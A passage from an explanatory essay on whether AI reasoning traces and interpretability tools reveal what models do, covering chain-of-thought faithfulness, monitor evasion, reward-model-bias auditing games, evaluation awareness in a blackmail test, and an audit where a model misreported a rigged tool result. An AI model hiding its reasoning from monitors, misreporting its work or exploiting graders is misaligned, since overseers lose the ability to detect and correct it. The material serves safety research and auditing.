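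Chen and colleagues also studied models that had learned to exploit hints for a higher score during reinforcement learning. The models' reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the main experiment on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. He used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, and the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and didn't reliably rise with model size.

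These percentages depend heavily on the details of the experiment. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's version, almost double its earlier result, perhaps because his hints were more explicit and his definition of acknowledgment was broader. He also scored the traces by two methods, which gave Qwen3.5-27B 68.3% and 98.9%. A buyer can therefore learn very little from a single faithfulness score, though comparisons within one experiment are more informative.

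The written reasoning acknowledged the hint 79.4% of the time when the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, and 35.5% of the time when it was presented as the model's own choice in an earlier conversation. This is somewhat reassuring for people looking for rule-breaking, but less so for people looking for ordinary bias.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in models' answers. For example, a model might answer yes both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A, with a plausible argument each time. At least one argument must be wrong, and the pattern suggests that something other than the arguments led to the answers. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on these tests but were still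 not entirely faithful.

### Hints that arrive through a tool

A coding agent gets much of its information from files and web pages, not from the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether this matters. They asked for a view on matters such as a county's vote on resettling refugees, and gave the model evidence of the user's own opinions. Sometimes the evidence was in the user's message, and sometimes it came back from a tool, for instance as a batch of emails. They then counted how often an answer matched the user's opinion without any statement in the reasoning that the model was tailoring it:

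$$\text{silent matches} = \text{matching answers} \times (1 - \text{share with tailoring stated})$$

If half of the answers match and the reasoning mentions the tailoring in 60% of those, the other 40% are silent matches, which make up 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4).

The 15 models included several from 2026, such as DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. All 15 mentioned the tailoring in their reasoning less often when the evidence came through a tool than when the same text came in a message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points in GLM 5.2 to 77 in OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also mentioned it less often when they had to infer the opinion from raw material than when it was explicit in a summary. Telling a model that someone would monitor its reasoning made little difference to the gap between tools and messages.

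Some of the silent matches could be coincidences. Depending on the condition, answers matched the user's opinion only 43% to 58% of the time, and with two sides to each question, a model that ignored the evidence might match that opinion about half the time. Gema and colleagues counted only questions on which the model took no firm position without the evidence, which reduces the number of coincidences but can't eliminate them. Still, the result suggests that if a note in some old file led the software firm's agent to delete the folder, the note may not appear in the agent's reasoning.

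### Who gets to see which text?

People who discuss "the model's reasoning" are often looking at different things. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four tiers of access. The last column applies each tier to the deleted files.

| Tier | Contents | Who might have it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal computation | Activations and the causal links between them | The model's developer |
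| Raw trace | Every token of working before the answer | The developer, or the software firm if it runs an open-weight model |
| Processed trace | A summary or filtered version of the raw trace | The software firm, if it rents the model |
| User-facing explanation | The account in an interface or report | The customer |

Information can disappear at each step. A summary may leave out expressions of doubt and reversals in the raw trace, making the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Developers have reasons not to release the raw trace, since competitors could train their own models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information. Davies and Bearman propose giving it only to qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers and evaluators embedded in the company. Developers have already shared raw traces with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

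In Young's experiment, someone who saw only the final answer would usually not have learned about the hint. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the raw traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgment, but the final answers may also omit it because answers to multiple-choice questions are short.

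### A monitor can succeed where an explanation fails

The software firm might not need a faithful account of the agent's reasoning if it can stop bad deletions. It could use a second model as a monitor, which would read the chain of thought and raise an alarm. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect a given behaviour from a given signal, and it doesn't always go together with faithfulness.

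Suppose the agent writes that a company policy requires it to delete the folder. No such policy exists, and the text has nothing to do with why the model chose the folder. But the text names a customer's folder, so the monitor stops the command. The behaviour was monitorable even though the reasoning was unfaithful. Now suppose the agent truthfully writes that it picked the folder because nobody had changed it since 2023. If the monitor has no information that the folder holds a customer's files, it won't flag the explanation, even though the explanation is faithful.

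Li and colleagues looked for the same separation in real models. In one experiment, DeepSeek-14B analysed 200 pieces of code for security flaws. The researchers found a direction in its activations associated with identifying a flaw. Removing it changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random directions. This is modest evidence that the written step reflected something the model used.

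Three other models then acted as a jury, judging whether each analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. They saw the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer, yet they were right only 42% of the time. Labelling every analysis "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. In one case, DeepSeek-14B described a memory error that couldn't happen, and all three jury models accepted it. Two humans who judged the analyses agreed with each other much more closely than the jury agreed with either of them. The errors therefore came mostly from the jury models, and longer or more faithful traces might not have prevented them.

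The other experiment used hints from a supposed expert. In a small test, a monitor correctly classified all 22 cases as changed or unchanged by the hint. Li and colleagues tried seven times to find a compact part of the network responsible for the hint's effect but failed, so they couldn't check whether the reasoning described it faithfully. Classifying the cases didn't require the reasoning, because a rule that used only the final answer also got all 22 right.

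Li and colleagues want researchers to list each step in such a claim (from computation to trace, from trace to answer, and from both to the monitor's verdict) and mark it as supported, unsupported or assumed. Based on the hint experiment, they would let a university use the monitor to flag similar answers, but not let it show students the trace as an account of how the model reached its answer. This rule seems sensible, and it would also stop companies from using a monitor's success rate to advertise a model as explainable.

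### Why OpenAI keeps its graders away from the reasoning

A developer that finds bad intentions in a chain of thought could penalise them during training. Suppose a coding model writes that it will make a test pass by faking the result, and then does so. If the automated grader reads this and lowers the score, the model can improve its score either by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it. Davies and Bearman, citing research by Baker and colleagues, warn that such penalties create pressure to hide the intention instead of changing the behaviour, and the developer then loses the evidence as well.

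For this reason, OpenAI tries to avoid grading the chain of thought (CoT) during reinforcement learning. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says OpenAI is "fairly confident that there are no significant direct CoT grading pressures" on its newest model. This wording does not rule out small or indirect pressures. Indirect pressure can arise even when a grader sees only the answer, because training on its scores changes the network that writes both the answer and the reasoning.

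### What changed with GPT-6 Astra?

OpenAI used to find it somewhat reassuring that its models had little control over their reasoning, as shown by the article *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. If a model can't change its written reasoning when asked, it probably can't change it to avoid a monitor either.

This is much less true of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. In one set of tests, users ask a model to solve a problem while following a rule in its reasoning, such as writing only in lower case. When the reasoning was about a thousand tokens long, Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. When a user told it not to think about a history question, Astra filled its reasoning with a description of a quiet room and still gave the right answer.

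On the day of the release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra's monitorability had decreased. The company's tests score a monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it catches by the share of harmless cases it clears, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. Monitors that could read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the difference arose because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more, but it remained in two of the tests, where the reasoning often justified an answer the researchers had influenced as though Astra had reached it independently.

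Astra was also better than earlier models at evading monitors when OpenAI instructed it to. But OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide necessary reasoning in innocent-looking text, so the risk may be mostly limited to tasks it can do without writing out its reasoning. In one set of sabotage tests, a sensitive monitor with access to both Astra's actions and its reasoning caught almost all of the sabotage.

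OpenAI released Astra partly because it seemed better behaved. In a simulation of about 54,000 coding tasks, it received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a monitor raised these flags, so some of the difference could come from Astra being harder to monitor. This probably doesn't explain all of it, because OpenAI's tests also suggest that very destructive actions are usually obvious without reading the model's reasoning.

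Nearly all of these results come from OpenAI. The company has released datasets and code for its monitorability tests, so outsiders can run many of them, but some use private data. OpenAI doesn't yet know why Astra gained so much control over its reasoning. It doesn't think changes to the architecture caused the gain, and has found that the gain came with a better ability to work without written reasoning.

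### Is readable reasoning here to stay?

The argument for relying on written reasoning is that a language model has a fixed number of layers, so if a task is too long to do in its activations alone, it has to write something down, and a monitor can read what it writes. This also limits what the hint experiments can show. They test models where they have least need to write, since copying an expert's answer takes no working, whereas planning a complicated sabotage would normally take a lot.

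Written reasoning is also easy to inspect. An engineer with no training in machine learning can read it, whereas recovering unwritten content from a model's activations takes specialists. It can help reveal intentions, too. If a model does badly on a safety test, its actions alone may not show whether it failed on purpose. OpenAI found that monitors with access to the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions. In July 2026, the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught them if it had been running.

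However, when Gema and colleagues gave a stronger monitor, GPT-5.6-Luna, access to the reasoning, it did detectably better when the evidence of the user's opinions was in the user's message, but not when that evidence came through a tool.

The opposing case is that readable reasoning is a by-product of how developers currently build and train models. Researchers have built small models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words. Davies and Bearman know of no frontier model confirmed to work this way, but they think competition could push developers towards it, because putting every intermediate step into words is slow. Press reports have claimed that Astra passes information through some of its layers repeatedly, which would let it do more computation before writing each word, but OpenAI has not clearly confirmed this.

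A model's written reasoning can become harder to read even without a new architecture. When OpenAI published excerpts from its agents' reasoning after one incident, it added translations into plain English. Google DeepMind has reported that its latest model, Gemini 4 Argon, is harder to monitor than earlier ones, though its reasoning is still legible. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

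Recent evidence favors the by-product view. The argument from necessity is sound, but it applies only to tasks that are too hard for the model to do without written reasoning, and that category is shrinking. The UK's AI Security Institute suggests that the length of task Astra can complete without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. The public also cannot rely on developers' fear of bad publicity to keep models monitorable. Davies and Bearman point out that OpenAI faced considerable scrutiny over Astra's lower monitorability and released the model anyway.

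Developers could report the longest task each new model can finish without writing out its reasoning. For shorter tasks, a monitor would have to rely on the model's actions. Deleting a folder takes a single command, so the software firm should assume that its agent could do it without written reasoning, and require a person's approval before any deletion.

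## What does reverse-engineering a network's internals reveal?

If the coding agent deletes a folder without writing any reasoning, engineers can still look for the cause in its activations. They don't need to have saved the activations, because anyone with the model's weights and the exact text it received can recompute them. But a large model produces hundreds of thousands of numbers or more for every token, none of them labeled.

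In mechanistic interpretability, researchers usually choose the units to treat as the network's working parts, find out what each one responds to, trace how the units affect one another, and change some of them to check that the output changes as expected. They have explained several odd behaviours of frontier models this way, and traced at least one to faulty training data. They can't yet rule out that a model has hidden harmful tendencies.

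### More concepts than neurons

Early results from studying individual neurons, the obvious unit of analysis, were discouraging because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. In 2020, researchers described a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They called such neurons polysemantic because they have several meanings.

Superposition, the hypothesis that motivated weight-sparse transformers, would explain this. Under this hypothesis, a network represents each concept as a direction, meaning a pattern across many neurons, and has more directions than neurons. The 2023 Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates the idea with two neurons that store five concepts.

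Suppose the two activations are coordinates on a flat surface, and the five concepts are arrows from the centre, 72° apart. To check for "dog", a later layer computes how far the activations point along the dog arrow. If only a dog is present, at strength 1, the dog reading is 1 and the readings for the two neighbouring concepts are cos 72°, or 0.31. A threshold of 0.5 gives the right answer for all five concepts. But if both of dog's neighbours are present without a dog, the dog reading is 0.62, and the network wrongly detects one. The arrangement therefore works well only if concepts rarely occur together. Either neuron, viewed alone, would appear to respond to several unrelated things.

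### Learning the directions

If superposition is right, researchers need to recover the directions from the activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that tries to do this. It rewrites an activation *x* as a sum of a few learned directions *d<sub>i</sub>*:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+c\bigr), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so most of the strengths *f<sub>i</sub>* can be exactly zero. *W*<sub>enc</sub>, *b*, *c* and the directions are all adjustable, and training sets them to minimise

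$$L = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises a poor copy of the activation, and the second penalises the use of many directions. An SAE has far more directions than the activation has numbers. If the activation has 4,096 numbers per token, an SAE eight times as wide has 32,768 directions.

When the coding agent reads "old data", an SAE might rewrite one of its activations as the sum of 2.1 times one direction, 1.4 times a second, 0.3 times a third, and an error. If λ is 0.1, the third direction is worth using only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.03.

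Each direction is a candidate feature that still needs a description. Researchers or a language model read the passages where the direction is strongest and propose one, such as "files that nobody has changed recently". Researchers can then test whether the description predicts when the feature is active in new text.

A larger SAE may split one concept into several narrower ones. Its general features may also fail to activate where a more specific one does, so a feature that seems to track all animals might not activate for lions. Researchers have also trained SAEs on networks with random weights and found that the usual overall scores often can't show whether an SAE has captured anything the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues found the same weakness in some saliency maps.

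### Asking whether a network holds a particular fact

An engineer who already knows what to look for can train a linear probe instead of using a dictionary. The probe is usually a logistic regression like the bank's, with activations as the input variables. The software firm could collect activations from just before thousands of deletions, label each by whether the folder held a customer's files, and fit the probe's weights. If the probe then worked on new deletions, the activations must have contained information that separates customers' folders from others. The post *belief manifolds and how to steer along them 1* notes that simple linear probes can be very powerful.

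A successful probe doesn't show that the model *used* the information. The agent's early layers might encode that a folder belongs to a customer while nothing in the later layers depends on that information. The probe might also have learned to detect something else, such as how the firm names customer folders.

### Changing one part to find a cause

Activation patching tests whether a part of the network affects the output. A researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, copies an activation from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes.

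Suppose a researcher runs a model on "The parents", which needs a plural verb, and on "The parent", which needs a singular one, and scores each run by how strongly the model prefers "are" over "is". The plural run scores 4 and the singular run scores −3. Copying one neuron's activation from the singular run into the plural run lowers the plural run's score from 4 to 2. That neuron alone accounts for 2 of the 7 points that separate the runs, or about 29%.

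In an episode of O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World*, Emmanuel Ameisen, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, compares experiments like this to biology. He says someone studying a mouse would switch parts off to see what stops working, which a programmer wouldn't normally do to study software.

Patching one neuron at a time can miss neurons that work together, so researchers also test whole circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, did this for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Like Gao and colleagues, they froze everything outside a proposed circuit at its average value, but they also calculated the share of the model's score that survived:

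$$\text{share} = \frac{m(\text{circuit})-m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model})-m(\text{nothing})}$$

Here *m* is the model's preference for the correct verb, and "nothing" means that every unit is frozen. The researchers then froze the circuit and left the rest running. A perfect circuit would give a share of 1 in the first test and 0 in the second. A circuit of about 200 neurons came close to both. The sentences followed four fixed patterns, such as "The athlete that the managers like", so the result covers only a small piece of grammar.

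### How a model gets from Dallas to Austin

Patching every pair of units in a large model would take far too long, so researchers estimate the effects with an attribution graph. Each node is a unit active on one particular prompt, and each arrow has a number for how much one unit contributes to another. These numbers come from gradients, much as in post-hoc attribution methods, but they cover the network's internal parts as well as its inputs.

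The best-known example comes from Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who asked in 2025 how a model completes a sentence such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then find the capital of Texas. In the graph, units for Dallas activate units for Texas, which combine with units for "capital" to raise the score of "Austin". The model therefore takes the intermediate step without writing the word "Texas".

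Lindsey and colleagues drew this graph from a replacement model, in which learned features stand in for many of the original network's neurons but never reproduce their work exactly. The researchers add the difference back as an error term, so that the output on that prompt still matches the original network's. Suppose "Austin" gets a score of 5, with 2 from Texas, 1.5 from "capital", 0.5 directly from Dallas and 1 from the error. The graph would then give a sensible account of only four-fifths of the score. If a second route to the answer ran through the error term, the graph wouldn't show it.

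The key test is to change the middle step. If the Texas units do what their name suggests, replacing their activity with that of units for California should make the model answer "Sacramento". Arora and colleagues repeated the study on a version of Llama, using the model's own neurons. They found small groups of neurons for steps such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by adjusting them.

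Their graph has no reconstruction error because neurons are already part of the model. To get simple arrows, they treated each nonlinear step as a fixed multiplier, with its value from that prompt. The output stays the same, but the arrows describe only that prompt, and the multipliers could be quite different for a sentence about Chicago.

### Turning activations into text

An expert needs time to read even one of these graphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to get sentences directly. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two further-trained copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, receives the activation for a single token at a single layer and writes a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and tries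 to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average reconstruction error,

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

where *h* is the activation, *z* is the text and AR is the reconstructor. Always guessing the average activation would explain none of the variation between activations, and a perfect copy would explain all of it. The NLAs in the study explained 60% to 80%.

The formula does not require the text to be true or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training both copies on summaries by another Claude model, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be processing at that point. To check for a hidden code in the final versions, they paraphrased the explanations and translated them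 into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information must be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it in 2026. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In the NLA text, the auditors found references to Russian long before the model wrote any. One prompt mentioned vodka, but the references began before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the auditors changed it to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

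Another case is closer to the deleted files because the agent misreported its work. A user gave the model an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the auditors had rigged to return 492. Opus 4.6 answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Based on the NLA text, the model appeared to have computed 491 before it called the tool, and then relied on its own answer. The auditors checked this with an attribution graph. A feature for "ends with 91" was active while the model read the problem, and it influenced the final answer more than the feature for "ends in 92" that came from the tool.

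References to deception appeared in the NLA text only at the token where the model misreported the answer, so the auditors concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive. An engineer who saw only the word "deception" could easily have reached a more alarming conclusion.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLA text describes something that affects the model's output. Given a line ending in "grab it", Opus 4.6 tends to finish the couplet with "rabbit". They took the NLA text from the end of the first line, changed the rabbit to a mouse, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two results to the model's own activation made "mouse" and "house" the most common endings. But this worked only about half the time, and replacing the activation had no effect on Opus 4.6.

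### Does the model register that it is in a test?

Safety tests are less informative if a model can recognize them, because it may behave differently in real use. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him. In one transcript, its reasoning did not express any suspicion that it was being tested, but the NLA text for that transcript included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

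Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports how often this unspoken evaluation awareness appeared. When the model had a chance to take destructive actions while coding, the NLA text referred to a test in 16% of cases, although the model never wrote that it suspected one. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% in real Claude.ai conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on them.

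To get these rates, the researchers took 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if the NLA text for any of them referred to a test. If a grader wrongly flagged one explanation in a thousand, and its errors were independent, the method would wrongly count about 5% of transcripts. The low rate in real conversations suggests that mistakes are rarer than this, at least for ordinary text. The method flagged two of 50 of Anthropic's own coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing tests.

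The rates also moved as expected when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the conditions. They rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to sound more like real requests, and the rate fell or stayed the same in every one. When they added a direction associated with being tested to the model's activations, the rate rose. The NLA therefore seems to detect something real, but 26% is not the probability that the model assigns to being in a test. The researchers recommend using the figures only to compare tests or conditions.

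### An auditing game

In another experiment, researchers gave an automated auditor a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had deliberately made misaligned. Anthropic had trained the model on documents about a fictional study, which listed 52 biases in the reward models that score answers during training. It then taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. For example, the model put chocolate in recipes because the fictional reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The auditor succeeded if it discovered that exploiting these biases was the common cause of such behaviors.

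With an NLA and no access to the training data, the auditor won 12% to 15% of the time. Without the NLA, it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

The researchers had some advantages that a real auditor would lack. They used a layer where earlier work had already located features for reward-model bias, and NLA output from a later layer contained no mention of reward models. They also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, because they thought the earlier rules undervalued it. When the auditor could search the documents from the first stage of training, it did well without the NLA, and adding the NLA didn't help.

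### When the explanation is false

NLA text often contains invented details. One explanation of the rabbit couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of these errors stayed about the same throughout training. General themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby tokens.

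A reader can check a quotation against the prompt, but not a claim about the model's hidden reasoning. The verbaliser is itself a language model, and it might infer things that the activation doesn't contain. It may also be unable to put some information into words. Anthropic therefore treats NLA text as a source of hypotheses and looks for confirmation by other methods.

NLAs also require a lot of compute. Each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe, so describing every token's activation is impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. A long session with a coding agent can easily exceed that.

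### Were neurons readable all along?

Researchers began training SAEs because they thought neurons were too hard to interpret. A study by Arora and colleagues, first released in January 2026, raised doubts about this. Earlier comparisons of neurons with SAE features had mostly used the output of a whole block of neurons, after the network had mixed their activations together. Arora and colleagues used each neuron's activation before the mixing, which made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller. When they also used a better method of estimating each neuron's importance, the circuits were about as small as those from SAE features.

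The dispute became public in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata had helped discover the cat-and-car neuron. He now argues that it detects V shapes, which occur in a cat's face and in the front of a car seen at an angle. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes lower its activation.

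Cammarata thinks most apparently unrelated meanings in a neuron arise when its original function branches out during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he treats the positive and negative signs of each neuron's activation as separate *poles*. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A neuron with an unrelated function at each pole would therefore count as two poles with one main function each.

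Cammarata's earlier project at OpenAI had found only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that this figure isn't directly comparable with the later 90%. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. That is still a very large increase, though he had better tools this time, and his figures depend on what counts as one meaning. He acknowledges that the 90% also depends on how weak activations are treated, and warns against relying on its exact value.

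Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose and that several of his examples still look polysemantic. The objection is serious because someone who sees all of a neuron's inputs first can often find a phrase that covers them. A fairer test is whether the phrase predicts how the neuron responds to new inputs.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical follow-up, reports tests of this kind on a newer Qwen model. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, however. Describing the Titanic neuron as "ships" would do well against it, but badly against passages about other ships. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate strong activations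 token by token, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

They also switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of the model under study, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit to 23 open models. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Even if every neuron is readable, explaining one token of a larger model means interpreting many more neurons.

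Some of the disagreement is about whether to name a neuron by what activates it or by what it does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that is active in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Those topics have little in common, but in both the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". Judged by their effects, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled.

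The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that the two ideas are distinct, so making neurons readable would not remove superposition. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons that all write to a shared list of 4,096 numbers, so their directions have to overlap, however clear each neuron's job is.

Some concepts may not correspond to a single neuron or direction. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* describes models that represent the days of the week as a loop, with Sunday next to Monday. The loop takes at least two directions, and no single one would mean much alone. The best unit of analysis may depend on the question. Neurons have the advantage that nobody has to train a second network to find them, and the recent results are good enough that researchers should probably try neurons first.

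### Full understanding or useful tools?

Cammarata hopes to eventually understand whole networks. In his view, each neuron that researchers explain narrows down what its neighbours could be doing, like answers in a crossword. He also thinks "deception" is too crude a category to search for, because deceptive behaviour probably arises from many smaller mechanisms that researchers will recognise only after mapping the network. If he is right, mapping everything could be easier than finding the few parts that matter for safety.

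In December 2025, Nanda's team chose a different approach, which it calls pragmatic interpretability. Researchers start with a specific safety problem, find a task that measures progress on it, and try the simplest methods first. If asking the model a question or training a linear probe works as well as a sparse autoencoder, they use the simpler method.

The disappointing record of SAEs supports this approach. In *Methodological disaster zone*, Potts, of Stanford University, reviews common complaints, including that training SAEs is more art than science and that they do worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts. He doesn't treat these setbacks as a crisis, noting that researchers who train models to follow instructions also had setbacks but carried on and made progress.

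*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports a similar comparison for neurons. Selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. A trained classifier is therefore the better choice for an engineer who has labels. Neurons and NLAs are more useful to an auditor who doesn't yet know what to look for and so has no labels.

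The pragmatic programme has the better record so far. The auditors of Opus 4.6 found the faulty training data without understanding most of the network. But a collection of useful tools can't provide the assurance that a complete account of a network might, and nobody has produced one for any frontier model.

Nanda argues that interpretability won't reliably find deception in advanced models, although he values it as one safeguard among several. Researchers can confirm a mechanism once they have found it, but to rule one out they would need to know they had overlooked nothing. He makes a similar point about Cammarata's neurons. A neuron for pointed objects might look harmless, yet contribute to a dangerous plan whenever a neuron for socks is also active.

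### Why finding nothing proves little

A search can fail because the tool doesn't cover the part that matters. An SAE may have no feature for the concept, or the mechanism may run through the error term of an attribution graph. In the auditing game, an NLA from the wrong layer contained no mention of reward models, although the researchers knew the model had learned to exploit them.

In the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it suspected it was being tested. A search of the NLA text from tokens right next to these statements found no sign of that suspicion.

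Switching a part off can also mislead. If two parts of a network can each do the same job, removing either one alone changes nothing, and a researcher who tests them separately may conclude that neither matters. Arora and colleagues' second test helps with this by freezing the whole circuit. If a backup remained outside the circuit, the model would still perform well.

The results of the auditing game give an idea of how little a clean report is worth. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden motive. Her tools would find it 15% of the time if it existed, and never raise a false alarm. If she finds nothing, the probability falls only to

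$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.85}{0.10 \times 0.85 + 0.90} \approx 8.6\%$$

With tools that succeeded 90% of the time, it would fall to about 1.1%. But researchers can measure the success rate only on motives they planted themselves, and a motive that arose naturally could be much harder to find.

Looking inside a model can reveal what behavioural tests miss. Developers sometimes try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, then question it to check that the knowledge is gone. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining neurons helped to show how.

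Engineers investigating the deleted files might find a feature for "customer data" that was inactive when the agent chose the folder. This wouldn't show that the model had no information about whose files they were, because another feature or layer could have carried it. A more useful experiment would be to rerun the agent on a copy of the server with that feature switched on. If the agent then stopped to ask before deleting anything, but didn't stop when they switched on random features instead, the engineers would have found a way to influence the decision, though they might have missed other things that affect it.

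## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

A loan officer could make worse decisions when every recommendation comes with an explanation, even a faithful one, because a sensible-sounding reason might stop her from checking the application herself. Researchers test for this by giving people a task, showing explanations to only some of them, and comparing how many mistakes each group makes.

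In most of these experiments, explanations made people a little more likely to follow the system, whether it was right or wrong, and hardly changed how often they decided correctly. Explanations have been more useful for predicting what a model will do and for finding its faults.

### How often do researchers test explanations on people?

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, tried to count the papers that test explanations on people. They worked with a librarian at MIT Lincoln Laboratory to search Scopus, a database of academic papers, and found 18,254 with phrases such as "explainable AI" in their titles and abstracts. They kept the 253 in which a word like "user" or "human" came just before a word like "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". Three people scored each of these by hand. They excluded 16 as off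 topic, found no human test in 109, and found one in 128, or 0.7% of the original total. A news article from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans*, gives 126 instead of 128 and quotes Suh as having expected 30% or 40%.

The true share is probably much higher than 0.7%, because that figure counts the other 18,001 papers as not having tested people, though nobody scored them. The search terms also didn't include "study" or "participants", so the search would have missed an abstract that mentioned only "a user study with 40 participants". Suh and colleagues cite an earlier survey by Nauta and colleagues, which found that one in five of 300 papers from leading AI conferences tested a method on users. That seems a better estimate, but it is still low for a field whose researchers claim to make systems understandable.

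Many of the tests that Suh and colleagues did find were weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part, and some had only two or three experts. Many only asked people whether they found the method explainable.

### What would count as helping?

People show appropriate reliance if they follow a system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a loan,

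$$\text{accuracy} = a f + (1-a)c$$

where *a* is the share of cases the system gets right, *f* is the share of right recommendations that the officer follows, and *c* is the share of wrong ones that she overrules.

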